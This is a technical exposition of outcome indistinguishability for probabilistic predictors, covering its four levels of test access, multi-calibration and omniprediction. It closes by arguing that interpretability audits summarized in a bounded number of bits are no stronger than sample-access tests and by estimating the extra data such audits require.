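# Outcome indistinguishability against tests that see inside the predictor, and what it means for interpretability-based oversight

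## Predictions, outcomes and tests: the basic definition

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for judging algorithms that assign probabilities to uncertain events, such as a patient's survival or a borrower's repayment of a loan. An algorithm meets the standard when no test in a chosen collection can tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random using the algorithm's probabilities. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard, borrowing from cryptography the idea that two things count as the same if nobody with limited computing power can tell them apart. The definition has four versions of increasing strength, which let tests inspect more of the algorithm, from nothing to its full code.

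### What a probability means for one patient

Suppose a program gives a cancer patient a 70% chance of being alive in five years. After five years, the patient is either alive or dead. Nobody can rerun those years, so this one patient's outcome can't show that 70% was right and 60% was wrong.

The number can describe a group, meaning that 70 in 100 patients like this one survive. This works when the software has only a few coarse facts, such as age and the shape of a tumour's boundary, because many people share them. But every patient belongs to many groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a philosophy professor wondering about his chance of reaching 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and each of those groups presumably has its own survival rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and doctors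 face it too. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) reports that valid statistical methods can give the same patient very different risks. Narrowing the group eventually stops helping, because once the record includes a genome, every patient (identical twins aside) is a group of one, where the survival rate is either 0 or 1.

People have long disagreed about what such numbers mean, and still do. Richard von Mises, who defined probabilities as frequencies in endless sequences of trials, held that a single person's "probability of death" has no meaning. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviews nine conceptions of probability and concludes that individual risk is a deeply problematic concept, though usable with care. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability, even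 one assigned to a fair die, is the output of some prediction method and depends on what that method leaves out. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. On Höltgen's account, they presumably based that figure on women with her gene mutation, and could have reached a different one by grouping women differently.

This is a practical problem for anyone building a prediction algorithm. Höltgen quotes Dwork's complaint that without a definition "we don't even know what it is that the ideal algorithm should satisfy". Outcome indistinguishability does not define what a single 70% means. It replaces that question with one that can be checked against data: would anyone notice a difference if people really lived or died with the probabilities the predictor assigns?

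### Nature, the predictor and the test

Dwork and colleagues call the unknown process behind real outcomes *Nature*. It produces cases, and each case i is a string of bits, such as a coded patient record. For each case it also produces an outcome o*, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true probability that case i has outcome 1 is p*(i). The definition assumes almost nothing about p*. It may be 0 or 1 for every case, which would make the world deterministic, or it may take any values in between. Gopalan and Hu (2025) stress in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that people see only outcomes, never p* itself.

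A *predictor* p̃ is a function that gives each case i a probability p̃(i). We can use it to simulate outcomes by drawing a case from the same distribution as real cases and tossing a coin that lands "yes" with probability p̃(i). We call the result õ. If the cases are patient files, each simulated file is genuine except that the coin toss replaces the patient's actual outcome.

A *distinguisher*, or test, is a computation A that takes a case and an outcome, and perhaps some information about the predictor, and returns 0 or 1. A 1 is neither praise nor blame. All that matters is whether 1 comes up more often on genuine files than on simulated ones. That gap is the test's *advantage*:

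advantage of A = | Pr[A(i, o*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p̃) = 1] |

The p̃ after the semicolon stands for whatever access the test has to the predictor. Given a class 𝒜 of tests and a small number ε, the predictor satisfies (𝒜, ε)-outcome indistinguishability if every test in 𝒜 has advantage at most ε.

Suppose, for example, that a fifth of the patients smoke, half of the smokers survive, and the predictor gives smokers a 60% chance on average. A test that returns 1 when the patient smokes and survived will return 1 on 10% of the genuine files and 12% of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 0.02. The predictor fails this test if ε is 0.01 but passes if ε is 0.05, even though its predictions for smokers are ten percentage points too high on average. The definition tolerates errors confined to small groups unless ε is very small.

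A little algebra shows where any advantage has to come from. On a given case, a test returns 1 with probability p·A(i, 1) + (1 − p)·A(i, 0), where p is p*(i) for genuine files and p̃(i) for simulated ones. Subtract, and average over cases (E stands for that average):

advantage of A = | E[ (A(i, 1) − A(i, 0)) · (p*(i) − p̃(i)) ] |

So a test can distinguish real outcomes from those drawn from the predictions only through cases where its answer depends on the outcome and the predictor is wrong. Overestimates and underestimates in these cases cancel out unless the test's answers correlate with them, so the test needs some information about where the predictor is too high and where it is too low.

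### Hidden halves

In an example from Dwork and colleagues, half of all cases have p* = 1 and the other half have p* = 0. No efficient computation, given a case, can guess which half it belongs to with odds noticeably better than even. A predictor that ignores the case and always returns 1/2 therefore passes every efficient test.

To see why, suppose some efficient test A had an advantage of 0.05, returning 1 more often on genuine files. (If it returns 1 less often on them, we can swap its answers.) We can then guess the outcome of a new case by tossing a fair coin to get a made-up outcome u and running A on the case with u. If A returns 1, we guess u; if it returns 0, we guess the opposite. Let a be the chance that A returns 1 when it receives the true outcome, and b the chance when it receives the false one. The guess is right with probability a/2 + (1 − b)/2, which equals 1/2 + (a − b)/2.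 Because a fair coin produces the true outcome half the time, the advantage of A is a − (a + b)/2, which also equals (a − b)/2. So the guesser is right 55% of the time, but we assumed that no efficient guesser can be. This way of turning a distinguisher into a guesser goes back to Andrew Yao in 1982, and it is still the central technique behind several results in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026).

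Giving the tests access to the predictor's code would change nothing here, because the code only outputs the constant 1/2.

Yet this predictor is wrong about every single case, by 1/2 each time. Passing the tests therefore does not mean being close to p*. Nor would an ordinary accuracy score give the game away. Gopalan and Hu recall that a predictor's average squared error splits into two parts, its own distance from p* and the randomness in Nature:

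E[(o* − p̃)²] = E[(p̃ − p*)²] + E[(o* − p*)²]

For the constant prediction 1/2, the total score is always 1/4. All of it comes from the predictor's error in the case of the hidden halves, but from Nature's randomness if every patient's outcome is a fair coin toss.

Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that this means one can learn an incorrect model that no efficient inspection will expose. The result can also be read more favorably, since 1/2 is the best prediction anyone with those limits could make. Which reading matters more seems to depend on whether someone with greater resources will later rely on the predictions or try to exploit them.

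Hidden halves can be constructed if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of cryptography rests on this assumption. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983), in *How to Construct Random Functions*, use it to construct quickly computable functions that no efficient algorithm can tell from a table of random coin tosses. Suppose one bit of such a function, computed with a secret key, decides each outcome. Whoever holds the key can then predict every outcome perfectly, while the outcomes look like coin tosses to everyone else.

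Missing information can keep a test from telling the two halves apart, just as hard computation can. A genome identifies its owner but does not determine whether that person will repay a loan, so a test that receives only the genome cannot tell who will repay, however much computing power it has. If the right facts are added to the record, a predictor that used to pass may start to fail.

### How strong the tests may be

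Cryptographers call two distributions *computationally indistinguishable* if every efficient algorithm behaves almost identically on samples from either. The notion dates from 1982 work by Goldwasser and Micali and by Yao. Two distributions can be computationally indistinguishable even if they are statistically very different (Goldreich, 1990, *A Note on Computational Indistinguishability*). Outcome indistinguishability applies the idea to two distributions of case-outcome pairs with the same mix of cases, and also lets the test receive information about the predictor.

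A thought experiment in *Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) shows why the word "efficient" matters here. Alice tosses a coin and Bob must call it while it is still in the air. The coin's motion already determines the result, but Bob is right only half the time. If he has instruments that record the motion exactly, he is still right half the time, because he can't calculate the result before the coin lands. If the instruments are connected to a fast enough computer, he may do much better, even though only his resources have changed.

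Statements about tests therefore need a measure of resources. The usual one in this field is *circuit size*, the number of elementary logic gates (AND, OR, NOT and the like, each with at most two inputs) that a computation needs. A typical class 𝒜 contains every test that uses at most s gates. A circuit may have any fixed information wired into it, including a secret key, so the cryptographic halves stay hidden from circuits of size s only if using the key takes more than s gates.

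Counting gives hidden halves without any unproven assumption. Code the cases as 60-bit strings, about 10¹⁸ of them and all equally likely, and fix each outcome once and for all by a coin toss. Any one circuit then has a chance below e^(−10¹²) of getting more than 50.1% of the outcomes right. There are fewer than e^(10¹¹) circuits with a billion gates. Almost certainly, then, not one of them manages it. (The price is a Nature that amounts to a gigantic table, where the cryptographic version needs only a short formula and a key.)

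If the class 𝒜 is unrestricted, the definition requires p̃ to be close to p* on average. For any set S of cases, Dwork and colleagues define a subset test that returns the outcome when the case lies in S and 0 otherwise. The smoker test above is one example. Suppose 𝒜 contains the subset tests for all possible sets. One of those sets consists of exactly the cases where p* exceeds p̃. The errors on that set all have the same sign, so they don't cancel, and the test's advantage equals the predictor's underestimate averaged over the whole population. The set where p̃ exceeds p* gives the average overestimate in the same way. If both advantages are at most ε, the average distance between p̃ and p* is at most 2ε.

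With the hidden halves, the test that the constant predictor fails uses the set of patients who are bound to survive. It returns 1 on half of the genuine files and a quarter of the simulated ones, an advantage of 1/4, so the predictor fails badly. The test exists as a mathematical function, but running it requires sorting patients into the two halves, which no efficient computation can do.

A class of tests can also be too small to be useful. If its only test returns the outcome and ignores the case, then a predictor that gives every patient the population's overall survival rate passes with advantage zero. A claim that a predictor is outcome indistinguishable therefore means little without a specified class of tests and value of ε.

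### Weights, activations and tools that read them

The definition makes no assumption about how the predictor produces its numbers. In current AI, the predictor is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network combines each input with the weights in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. These intermediate numbers, called *activations*, change from one input to another. The final output can be a probability, for instance that a patient will survive or that a piece of code will crash.

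An *interpretability tool* is a method that takes a network's weights, its activations or both, and returns a claim about what the network is computing. It can be as simple as a small classifier that reads the activations on one input and returns yes or no. People who oversee AI systems want such tools because a network's outputs may not reveal everything they want to know about how the network produced them.

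Ideas very close to outcome indistinguishability already appear in research on AI oversight. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which concerns supervising AI through structured argument between models, includes a proof that constructs an estimator whose probabilities its opponent cannot distinguish from the truth. The opponent is a debate strategy, however, not a tool that inspects the estimator's weights.

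The definition formally allows a test to use a tool that looks inside the model, through the argument after the semicolon in A(i, o; p̃). But a distinguisher takes a case together with its outcome, and the definition compares its answers on genuine and simulated files, while much interpretability work examines a network without any outcome. This raises the questions of whether such a tool counts as one of these tests and, when it does, whether anyone can build a predictor that is guaranteed to pass.

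## What a test sees at each of the four levels

Whether a tool that looks inside a model counts as a test depends on how much of the predictor the tests may see. Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access and illustrate them with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival. The board receives a patient's old file, which may be genuine or simulated, and returns 0 or 1 without knowing which. The levels differ only in what else the board can see.

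### No access: the file and an outcome

At the lowest level the board has nothing else. A test is a function A(i, o) of a case and an outcome, and a predictor is (𝒜, ε)-no-access-OI if every A in 𝒜 satisfies

| Pr[A(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε

The predictor affects the verdict only through the simulated outcomes õ. The smoker test was of this kind.

Up to some error terms, this level is equivalent to *multi-accuracy*, which algorithmic fairness researchers defined in 2018. Given a collection 𝒞 of possibly overlapping groups of cases, a predictor is (𝒞, α)-multi-accurate if, in every group S in 𝒞, the average prediction is within α of the average outcome. ∇(S) denotes the gap between the two averages in S.

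To get from tests to groups, take the subset test for S, written A_S, which returns 1 when i is in S and the outcome is 1. On genuine files this happens with probability Pr[i ∈ S] times the average outcome in S, and on simulated files with probability Pr[i ∈ S] times the average prediction in S. Subtracting gives

advantage of A_S = Pr[i ∈ S] · ∇(S)

Suppose every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population. If all the tests A_S have advantage at most αγ, then every gap ∇(S) is at most α, so the predictor is (𝒞, α)-multi-accurate. The smoker test had an advantage of only 0.02 because of the factor Pr[i ∈ S].

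The other direction starts from an arbitrary deterministic test A and makes two groups out of it. S₁ contains the cases for which A returns 1 if the outcome is 1, and S₀ those for which it returns 1 if the outcome is 0. The earlier formula for the advantage multiplies each error p*(i) − p̃(i) by A(i, 1) − A(i, 0). That factor is 1 for cases in S₁ only, −1 for cases in S₀ only, and 0 for all others. The advantage is therefore the difference between the total error on S₁ and the total error on S₀, so

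advantage of A ≤ Pr[i ∈ S₁] · ∇(S₁) + Pr[i ∈ S₀] · ∇(S₀) ≤ ∇(S₁) + ∇(S₀)

A predictor that is multi-accurate to within ε/2 on all such groups is (𝒜, ε)-no-access-OI.

Neither conversion needs much extra computation. Checking whether a case is in S₁ takes one run of A with the outcome fixed at 1. Running A_S takes one check of whether the case is in S, plus one AND gate. So "no small test can detect the difference" and "the predictor is right on average in every group that a small circuit can pick out" are nearly the same claim.

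Multi-accuracy is a fairly weak claim. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, and a program assigns each patient a fixed prediction of either 0% or 100% at random. Any sizeable group that a small circuit can pick out will contain about as many patients with a prediction of 0% as with 100%. The average prediction in the group is then about 50%, which is correct, so the program is multi-accurate even though every individual prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

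### Sample access: the prediction for this patient

At the second level each file also shows the program's prediction for that patient. A predictor is (𝒜, ε)-sample-access-OI if every A in 𝒜 satisfies

| Pr[A(i, o*, p̃(i)) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ, p̃(i)) = 1] | ≤ ε

A test can ignore the prediction, so any no-access test is also a sample-access test. The board can now detect the program that assigns 0% and 100% at random, by checking whether the outcome matches the prediction. The two always match on simulated files but only half the time on genuine ones, which gives the test an advantage of 1/2.

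Both kinds of file carry the same number, p̃(i). A stricter definition, which Dwork and colleagues call *prediction indistinguishability*, compares files that carry Nature's own p*(i) with files that carry p̃(i), using real outcomes in both. They show that this is too strong a requirement. Suppose the outcomes are deterministic, and a test returns 0 with probability equal to the distance between the outcome and the number on the file. It never returns 0 when the number is p*(i). When the number is p̃(i), it returns 0 with probability equal to the average distance between p̃ and p*. Passing this one simple test would therefore require p̃ to be close to p*, which is infeasible in general, as the hidden halves showed.

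A small example separates the first two levels. Four cases are equally likely:

| Case | Group | Real outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | 1 | 0.2 |
| b | {a, b} | 0 | 0.8 |
| c | {c, d} | 1 | 0.5 |
| d | {c, d} | 0 | 0.5 |

The average outcome and the average prediction are both 1/2 in each group. Every no-access test built from these groups therefore has advantage 0, even though the predictor has a and b the wrong way round. One sample-access test returns 1 when the prediction is at least 0.7 and the outcome is 1. Only b has a prediction that high, and b's real outcome is 0, so the test never returns 1 on genuine files. On simulated files it returns 1 with probability 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.2, so its advantage is 0.2.

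A no-access test could have caught the same mistake by singling out b. That is easy with four cases, but with millions, picking out everyone whose prediction is at least 0.7 may take as much computation as the predictor itself. The case determines the prediction, so putting the prediction on the file adds no information, but it saves the test from having to compute it.

### Multi-calibration

The second level's counterpart in terms of groups is *multi-calibration*, which extends calibration. A predictor is *calibrated* if about 70% of patients who receive a prediction of 70% survive, and likewise for every other value. Gopalan and Hu restate this as indistinguishability, saying that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pair (prediction, real outcome) has the same distribution as the pair (prediction, simulated outcome). Multi-calibration also requires calibration within every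 group in a collection, so a test may see which groups the patient belongs to as well as the prediction and the outcome.

Real predictors are only approximately calibrated, so the definition of multi-calibration allows some error. The members of group S who receive prediction v form a slice of S. A slice counts if it holds at least a fraction α/k of the group, where k is the number of different predictions that occur in the group. The slices that don't count therefore add up to at most a fraction α of the group. A predictor is (𝒞, α)-multi-calibrated if, in every slice that counts, the average outcome is within α of v.

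Dwork and colleagues reject the easier option of allowing larger errors in smaller slices because it guarantees very little. A program could assign 1/α different predictions at random, making every slice so small that any error would be acceptable.

As before, a test that returns 1 when the case is in a given slice and the outcome is 1 has an advantage equal to the slice's probability times the error in it. In the example, the slice of {a, b} with prediction 0.8 contains only b. It has probability 1/4 and error 0.8, so the test's advantage is again 0.2.

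For the full equivalence the predictions must come from a fixed finite list. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into m equal bins and replace each prediction by the midpoint of its bin, which moves it by at most 1/(2m). For the rounded predictor, two statements hold:

- Suppose every group in 𝒞 has probability at least γ. If every test of the form "i is in S, the prediction is in this bin and the outcome is 1" has advantage at most α²γ/m, the predictor is (𝒞, α)-multi-calibrated.
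- Take any class 𝒜 of deterministic tests. For each test, each bin and each outcome, form the group of cases for which the test returns 1 when given that outcome and that bin's midpoint. If the predictor is multi-calibrated to within ε/4 on all these groups, it is (𝒜, ε)-sample-access-OI.

The bound α²γ/m is the product of three numbers: the group's minimum probability, γ; the minimum share of the group in a slice that counts, α/m; and the error we want to rule out, α. The 4 in ε/4 is there because each of the two outcomes can contribute up to α from the slices that count and up to α from those that don't.

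Suppose we use ten bins and want predictions to be right to within ten percentage points in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. For multi-accuracy, the theorem requires every test's advantage to be at most αγ = 0.005. For multi-calibration, the limit is 0.00005, a hundred times smaller, because the error could be confined to a slice containing only a hundredth of the group.

### Oracle access: predictions for other patients

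At the third level the board can run the program on anyone it likes. It might enter a relative of the patient, or the same patient with one fact changed. We write the test as A^p̃(i, o), where the superscript means that the test may ask for the prediction on any case j, and may choose j after reading the file. A predictor is (𝒜, ε)-oracle-access-OI if every such test in 𝒜 satisfies

| Pr[A^p̃(i, o*) = 1] − Pr[A^p̃(i, õ) = 1] | ≤ ε

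An oracle-access test can do anything a sample-access test can, because it can get p̃(i) with one query to the predictor about the patient in the file. Each query counts as a single gate in the test, however large the predictor is.

To see what the other queries add, return to the cases coded as 60-bit strings. The first half are the strings that begin with 0, and a coin toss fixes each of their outcomes once and for all. The second half begin with 1. Each of them has a partner in the first half, the string that differs only in the first bit, and has the same outcome as its partner. Suppose the predictor is exactly right on the first half and says 1/2 for every case in the second. (It needs a gigantic table to do this, so nobody would build it, but it makes the arithmetic easy.)

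Almost certainly, no sample-access test with a billion gates has more than a tiny advantage against this predictor. All the predictor's errors lie in the second half, where the prediction on the file is always 1/2 and so doesn't help the test. As before, we can turn a distinguisher into a guesser. A test with advantage x would yield a circuit of about the same size that guesses second-half outcomes correctly with probability 1/2 + 2x. By the same counting argument, almost certainly no circuit of that size guesses more than 50.1% of them correctly, so x is at most 0.0005.

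A test that can query the predictor needs only one query and a handful of gates for this task. It returns 0 if the case is in the first half. If the case is in the second half, the test flips the first bit to get the case's partner, queries the predictor on the partner, and returns 1 if the prediction equals the outcome on the file. On genuine files the two agree for every second-half case, so the test returns 1 half the time. On simulated files the outcome is a fair coin toss, so the test returns 1 a quarter of the time, which gives it an advantage of 1/4.

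The query has to depend on the file. Queries that a test makes before the file arrives add much less, as the next section explains. Dwork and colleagues also use related cases that a test can compare by querying when they prove that oracle access is strictly stronger than sample access.

Passing or failing at this level does not rank predictors by how close they are to the truth. A predictor that outputs 1/2 for every case in both halves returns nothing useful when queried, so by the counting argument it passes every billion-gate test with advantage at most 0.001. Yet its average distance from p* is 1/2, while the predictor in the example is only 1/4 away and fails, because its answers on the first half reveal its mistakes on the second. Failing it seems to me the right verdict for an audit, since the failure also points to a repair. Replacing each prediction in the second half with its partner's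 prediction would make every answer correct.

Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores used in the courts should have at least query access to the algorithm, not only a record of its past predictions.

### Code access: the program itself

At the top level the board receives the program's complete description, written ⟨p̃⟩, as a string of n bits. A predictor is (𝒜, ε)-code-access-OI if every A in 𝒜 satisfies

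| Pr[A(i, o*, ⟨p̃⟩) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ, ⟨p̃⟩) = 1] | ≤ ε

A test that has the predictor's code can run it on any case, so it can answer its own queries. It can also do things that no number of queries could do as directly, such as tracing which parts of a patient's file feed into the answer.

Running the predictor's code takes computation. At the lower levels we could fix a size for the tests, say a billion gates, but the same limit here can make code access weaker than oracle access. In the last example, a single query succeeded because the predictor did the lookup. A code-access test has to do the lookup itself, in a table with 2⁵⁹ entries (more than 10¹⁷), one for each case in the first half. A test with a billion two-input gates can read at most two billion bits, so it can't read most of the table or look up an arbitrary partner. The bits it does read are the same for every patient, so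 we could have wired them into a sample-access test of the same size, and those tests all fail.

For this reason Dwork and colleagues let the size of a code-access test depend on n as well as on the length of a patient's file. A predictor with s gates has a description of roughly s·log s bits, and a test can run the predictor from that description using s·(log s)^c gates, for some constant c. If tests may grow slightly faster than the description, they can therefore simulate a query, so the fourth level includes the third. If they may grow as any fixed power of n, they can also analyze the code at length.

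This makes the guarantee harder to meet, because enlarging a predictor to pass one set of tests also enlarges the tests.

### A stack of files

A real board would probably read many files before giving a verdict. Suppose it gets m files at once, with outcomes either all genuine or all simulated, and tells the two cases apart with advantage ε. If we replace the genuine outcomes with simulated ones one file at a time, the chance of a verdict of 1 shifts by ε in total over the m steps, an average of ε/m per step.

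A single-file test can exploit this by placing the file it has to judge at a random position in the stack. It fills the earlier positions with stored genuine files and the later ones with simulated files made by querying the predictor, then uses the board's verdict. Its advantage is ε/m. So if no such single-file test has an advantage above 0.001, no board of the corresponding size can have an advantage above 0.1 on a hundred files. Dwork and colleagues prove this for oracle access, and similar arguments work at the two lower levels if the tests can have the stored files and predictions built in.

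### Between the first two levels

Many users don't need their predictor to pass every sample-access test. Gopalan and Hu give the example of someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1, leaving it at home on a rainy day gives a loss of 0.9, and the other two outcomes give no loss. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) for carrying the umbrella and 0.9p for leaving it, so carrying it is best when p is at least 0.1. This person mainly wants to know whether following the forecast beats a rule of thumb such as "take it if the sky is grey".

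*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) turns this question into a test. Given a loss function and a rule of thumb, the test returns the loss from following the rule minus the loss from acting on the forecast. This difference need not be 0 or 1, so we compare averages. A predictor satisfies *loss OI* if, for every loss function and every rule in chosen families, the test's average output under real weather is within α of its average under simulated weather.

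In simulated weather the forecast is correct by construction, so acting on it does at least as well as following any rule. If the predictor satisfies loss OI, then in real weather the loss from acting on the forecast is at most α more than the loss from following the rule. A predictor is an *omnipredictor* if this bound holds for every loss and every rule in the families.

The test has two parts. The first is the loss from the rule of thumb, which does not involve the prediction, so a no-access test is enough to check it. The second is the loss from acting on the forecast, which depends only on the prediction and the outcome. If the real and simulated averages differ by at most γ for the first part and β for the second, the predictor satisfies loss OI to within β + γ. The first part amounts to multi-accuracy and the second to a form of calibration over the whole population. Researchers call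 the combination *calibrated multiaccuracy*. It lies between the two lower levels, since multi-calibration would also require calibration inside each group.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions, loss OI needs both parts. This had been unclear for a few years, since errors in one part might have cancelled errors in the other. The umbrella example shows how the proof works. Adding 0.1 to everyone's loss on rainy days, whatever they do, changes nobody's best choice, and it cancels out of the test, which only looks at a difference between two losses. But carrying the umbrella now gives a loss of 0.1 in any weather, while leaving it at home gives a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

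Take "always carry it" as the rule of thumb. Its cost is the same in real and simulated weather, so any gap that the test finds must come from the person who follows the forecast. That person's cost depends on the weather only on days when the umbrella stays at home, which are the days with a forecast below 10%. Loss OI therefore requires that

| E[(o* − p̃) · 1(p̃ < 0.1)] | ≤ α

where 1(p̃ < 0.1) is 1 on those days and 0 on all others. This is a calibration condition for low forecasts. Once we know that this part of the test is off by at most α, the part that belongs to any other rule of thumb can be off by at most 2α. So the forecasts must also be nearly right on average over the days when that rule leaves the umbrella at home, which is multi-accuracy.

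Omnipredictors need neither condition. In an example from Casacuberta and colleagues, each case is a random string of bits, and its outcome is 1 if the number of ones is odd. Each rule of thumb may look at only one bit, and no single bit helps predict the outcome, so always predicting 1/2 matches every rule for a broad family of losses. If we change the prediction to 1 for strings with an odd number of ones and leave it at 1/2 for the rest, the changed predictions are exactly right, so nobody who acts on them does worse. But the average prediction is now 3/4, while only half the outcomes are 1. The predictor therefore fails the simplest no-access test, which returns the outcome and ignores the case, with advantage 1/4.

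As in the partners example, an improvement has turned a pass into a fail. A failed outcome test shows that the probabilities are wrong somewhere, but it does not show that decisions based on them are worse than the available alternatives.

### Outcomes with more than two values

The definitions so far cover yes-or-no outcomes. *Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) extends outcome indistinguishability beyond these. With L possible outcomes, such as the stages of a disease, a prediction is a list of L probabilities. A sample-access test sees the case, one outcome and the whole list.

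Sample-access OI and multi-calibration are close to equivalent only when L, the number of possible outcomes, is small. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) shows that some predictor always passes all sample-access tests of a given size, and that the predictor's size only has to grow roughly in proportion to L. Multi-calibration is far more demanding because the predictions must be right within every slice of inputs that receive the same prediction, and the number of slices grows very quickly with L. If we round the probabilities to the nearest tenth, there are about ten different predictions when L is 2, but up to the order of 10¹⁰ when L is 11. A test of moderate size can't treat each of so many slices separately, so a predictor can pass all such tests and still be badly wrong in many slices.

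Hu and Vadhan prove that no construction can avoid this exponential growth, even with a single, very simple test, and even if we ask only for calibrated multiaccuracy with full calibration over the whole population. They get around this by weakening the requirement. For the standard measures of randomness they study, multiaccuracy plus a few specific calibration conditions is enough. These conditions are much like the single condition on low forecasts in the umbrella example.

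## Inspecting the model before the case is drawn

Many audits finish before anyone knows which cases the model will be used on. An auditor studies the model and writes a report, which other people consult when cases come in. Dwork and colleagues define a version of outcome indistinguishability for this arrangement and prove that it requires no more of the predictor than the sample-access version does, however thoroughly the auditor studied the model.

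### The lunchtime test

The name comes from cryptography. In a "lunchtime attack", an intruder uses someone's decryption machine while the owner is at lunch, but has to break the target message without the machine after the owner comes back. An intruder who can still use the machine after seeing the target message is a stronger opponent, and cryptographers define that attack separately.

A lunchtime test also has two stages. First, a pre-processing algorithm queries the predictor as often as it likes and writes a summary a, which is a string of t bits. It then loses access. In the second stage a file arrives, and the test A sees the case, the outcome, the prediction for that case and the summary. The predictor passes if every A in the class satisfies

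| Pr[A^a(i, o*, p̃(i)) = 1] − Pr[A^a(i, õ, p̃(i)) = 1] | ≤ ε

The first stage may take any amount of time and could even query the predictor on every possible case. The only limit is that its findings must fit into t bits.

This reduces to sample access, by Proposition 2.5 of the same paper. If the second-stage tests have at most s gates, there is a class 𝒜′ of ordinary sample-access tests, also with at most s gates, such that any predictor that passes 𝒜′ also passes the lunchtime tests with the same ε.

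The first stage can write only 2^t different t-bit summaries. For each test A and each summary a, build a sample-access test A′_a that has a wired in and otherwise does exactly what A does. Fixing some of a circuit's inputs adds no gates. Let 𝒜′ contain all of these tests. Whichever summary the first stage writes, the lunchtime test then behaves exactly like one member of 𝒜′, and the predictor passes every member.

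If 𝒜 already contains every test with at most s gates, 𝒜′ adds nothing new, because 𝒜 includes the tests with a summary wired in. The prediction on the file does matter, because without it the same argument reduces lunchtime tests to the no-access level.

### Summaries made by reading the code

In the definition, the first stage can only query the predictor, but the proof of Proposition 2.5 doesn't depend on how the summary was produced. The proof still works if someone writes the summary after reading the predictor's code, tracing its weights or training probes on its activations, because the result is still one of the 2^t possible summaries. So a predictor that passes 𝒜′ also passes every test of this size that relies on a t-bit summary of a white-box inspection. This extension is an inference from the proof, and apparently nobody has published it.

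It has close relatives. In cryptanalysis, researchers routinely assume that the first stage can read everything. In *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025), for example, a preprocessing algorithm reads an entire permutation directly and passes at most S bits of advice to a second algorithm, which may then make up to T queries. (A lunchtime test has no queries left at that point.)

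In the cryptographic version of the hidden halves, a short formula with a 128-bit secret key decides every outcome, and the predictor always returns 1/2. Suppose a careless programmer has left the key in the predictor's code, where nothing uses it. Querying the predictor would never reveal the key, since the answer is always 1/2. But an auditor who reads the code can copy the key into the summary. The second-stage test then uses the key to compute each patient's true outcome, and returns 1 if that matches the outcome on the file. It returns 1 on all genuine files and half of the simulated ones, so its advantage is 1/2.

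This doesn't contradict the inference, because the same circuit with the key wired in was already a sample-access test of the same size. The predictor was therefore failing 𝒜′ before anyone read the code, and reading it identified the failing test among 2¹²⁸ candidates. Advance inspection can't find a failing test if the predictor passes every candidate, but it can be the only practical way to find the fault in a predictor that was trained without any guarantee of passing.

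For the argument to hold, the summary must also be finished before the file arrives and be independent of it. The auditor may inspect the model again between files, as long as they have already given a verdict on the last one, because the summary used for each new file is still fixed independently of that file.

Auditors often break this condition by drawing up a test from the same files that they later use to measure its advantage. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) bound the resulting risk of error with a similar counting argument, applied to summaries of data instead of predictors. If everything the analyst has taken from the data fits into k bits, at most 2^k analyses could come next. If each would go wrong on fresh data with probability at most β, the chosen one goes wrong with probability at most 2^k·β.

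If a test is fixed before 10,000 genuine files are drawn, Hoeffding's inequality says that the measured share of files on which it returns 1 differs from the true share by more than 0.05 with probability at most 2e^(−50). If an auditor instead chooses the test using 50 bits of notes on those same files, the bound is multiplied by 2⁵⁰, which still leaves less than one chance in a million. With 100 bits of notes, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

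### What the summary costs in data

Passing 2^t times as many tests takes more data. Dwork and colleagues build a predictor in rounds. Each round uses real files to estimate the advantage of every test, and for N tests it needs about

log(N/δ)/ε²

files, up to a constant factor, where δ is the accepted chance that any of the estimates is badly off. The logarithm appears because the chance of a bad estimate for one test shrinks exponentially with the number of files, while having N tests only multiplies it by N. Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, notes that this logarithmic dependence holds at all four levels of access.

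A t-bit summary multiplies N by 2^t, which adds t·ln 2 to the logarithm. For t = 10,000 that is 6,931. With ε = 0.05 we divide by 0.0025, so the summary adds about 2.8 million files per round. Some other summaries, with the same ε:

| Summary | Bits | Added files per round |
|---|---|---|
| A risk score from 0 to 100 | 7 | 1,900 |
| 20 suspect topics from a catalogue of 1,000 | 200 | 55,000 |
| 1,250 characters of plain text | 10,000 | 2.8 million |
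| A 20-page report, 3,000 characters a page | 480,000 | 133 million |

There can be on the order of 1/ε² rounds, or 400 here. The simplest method draws fresh files for each round, because the predictor already depends on the earlier ones. For the 10,000-bit summary, this requires about 1.1 billion files in total. That is too many to collect for five-year survival, but perhaps not for a model that predicts whether code will crash, where each outcome takes seconds to observe.

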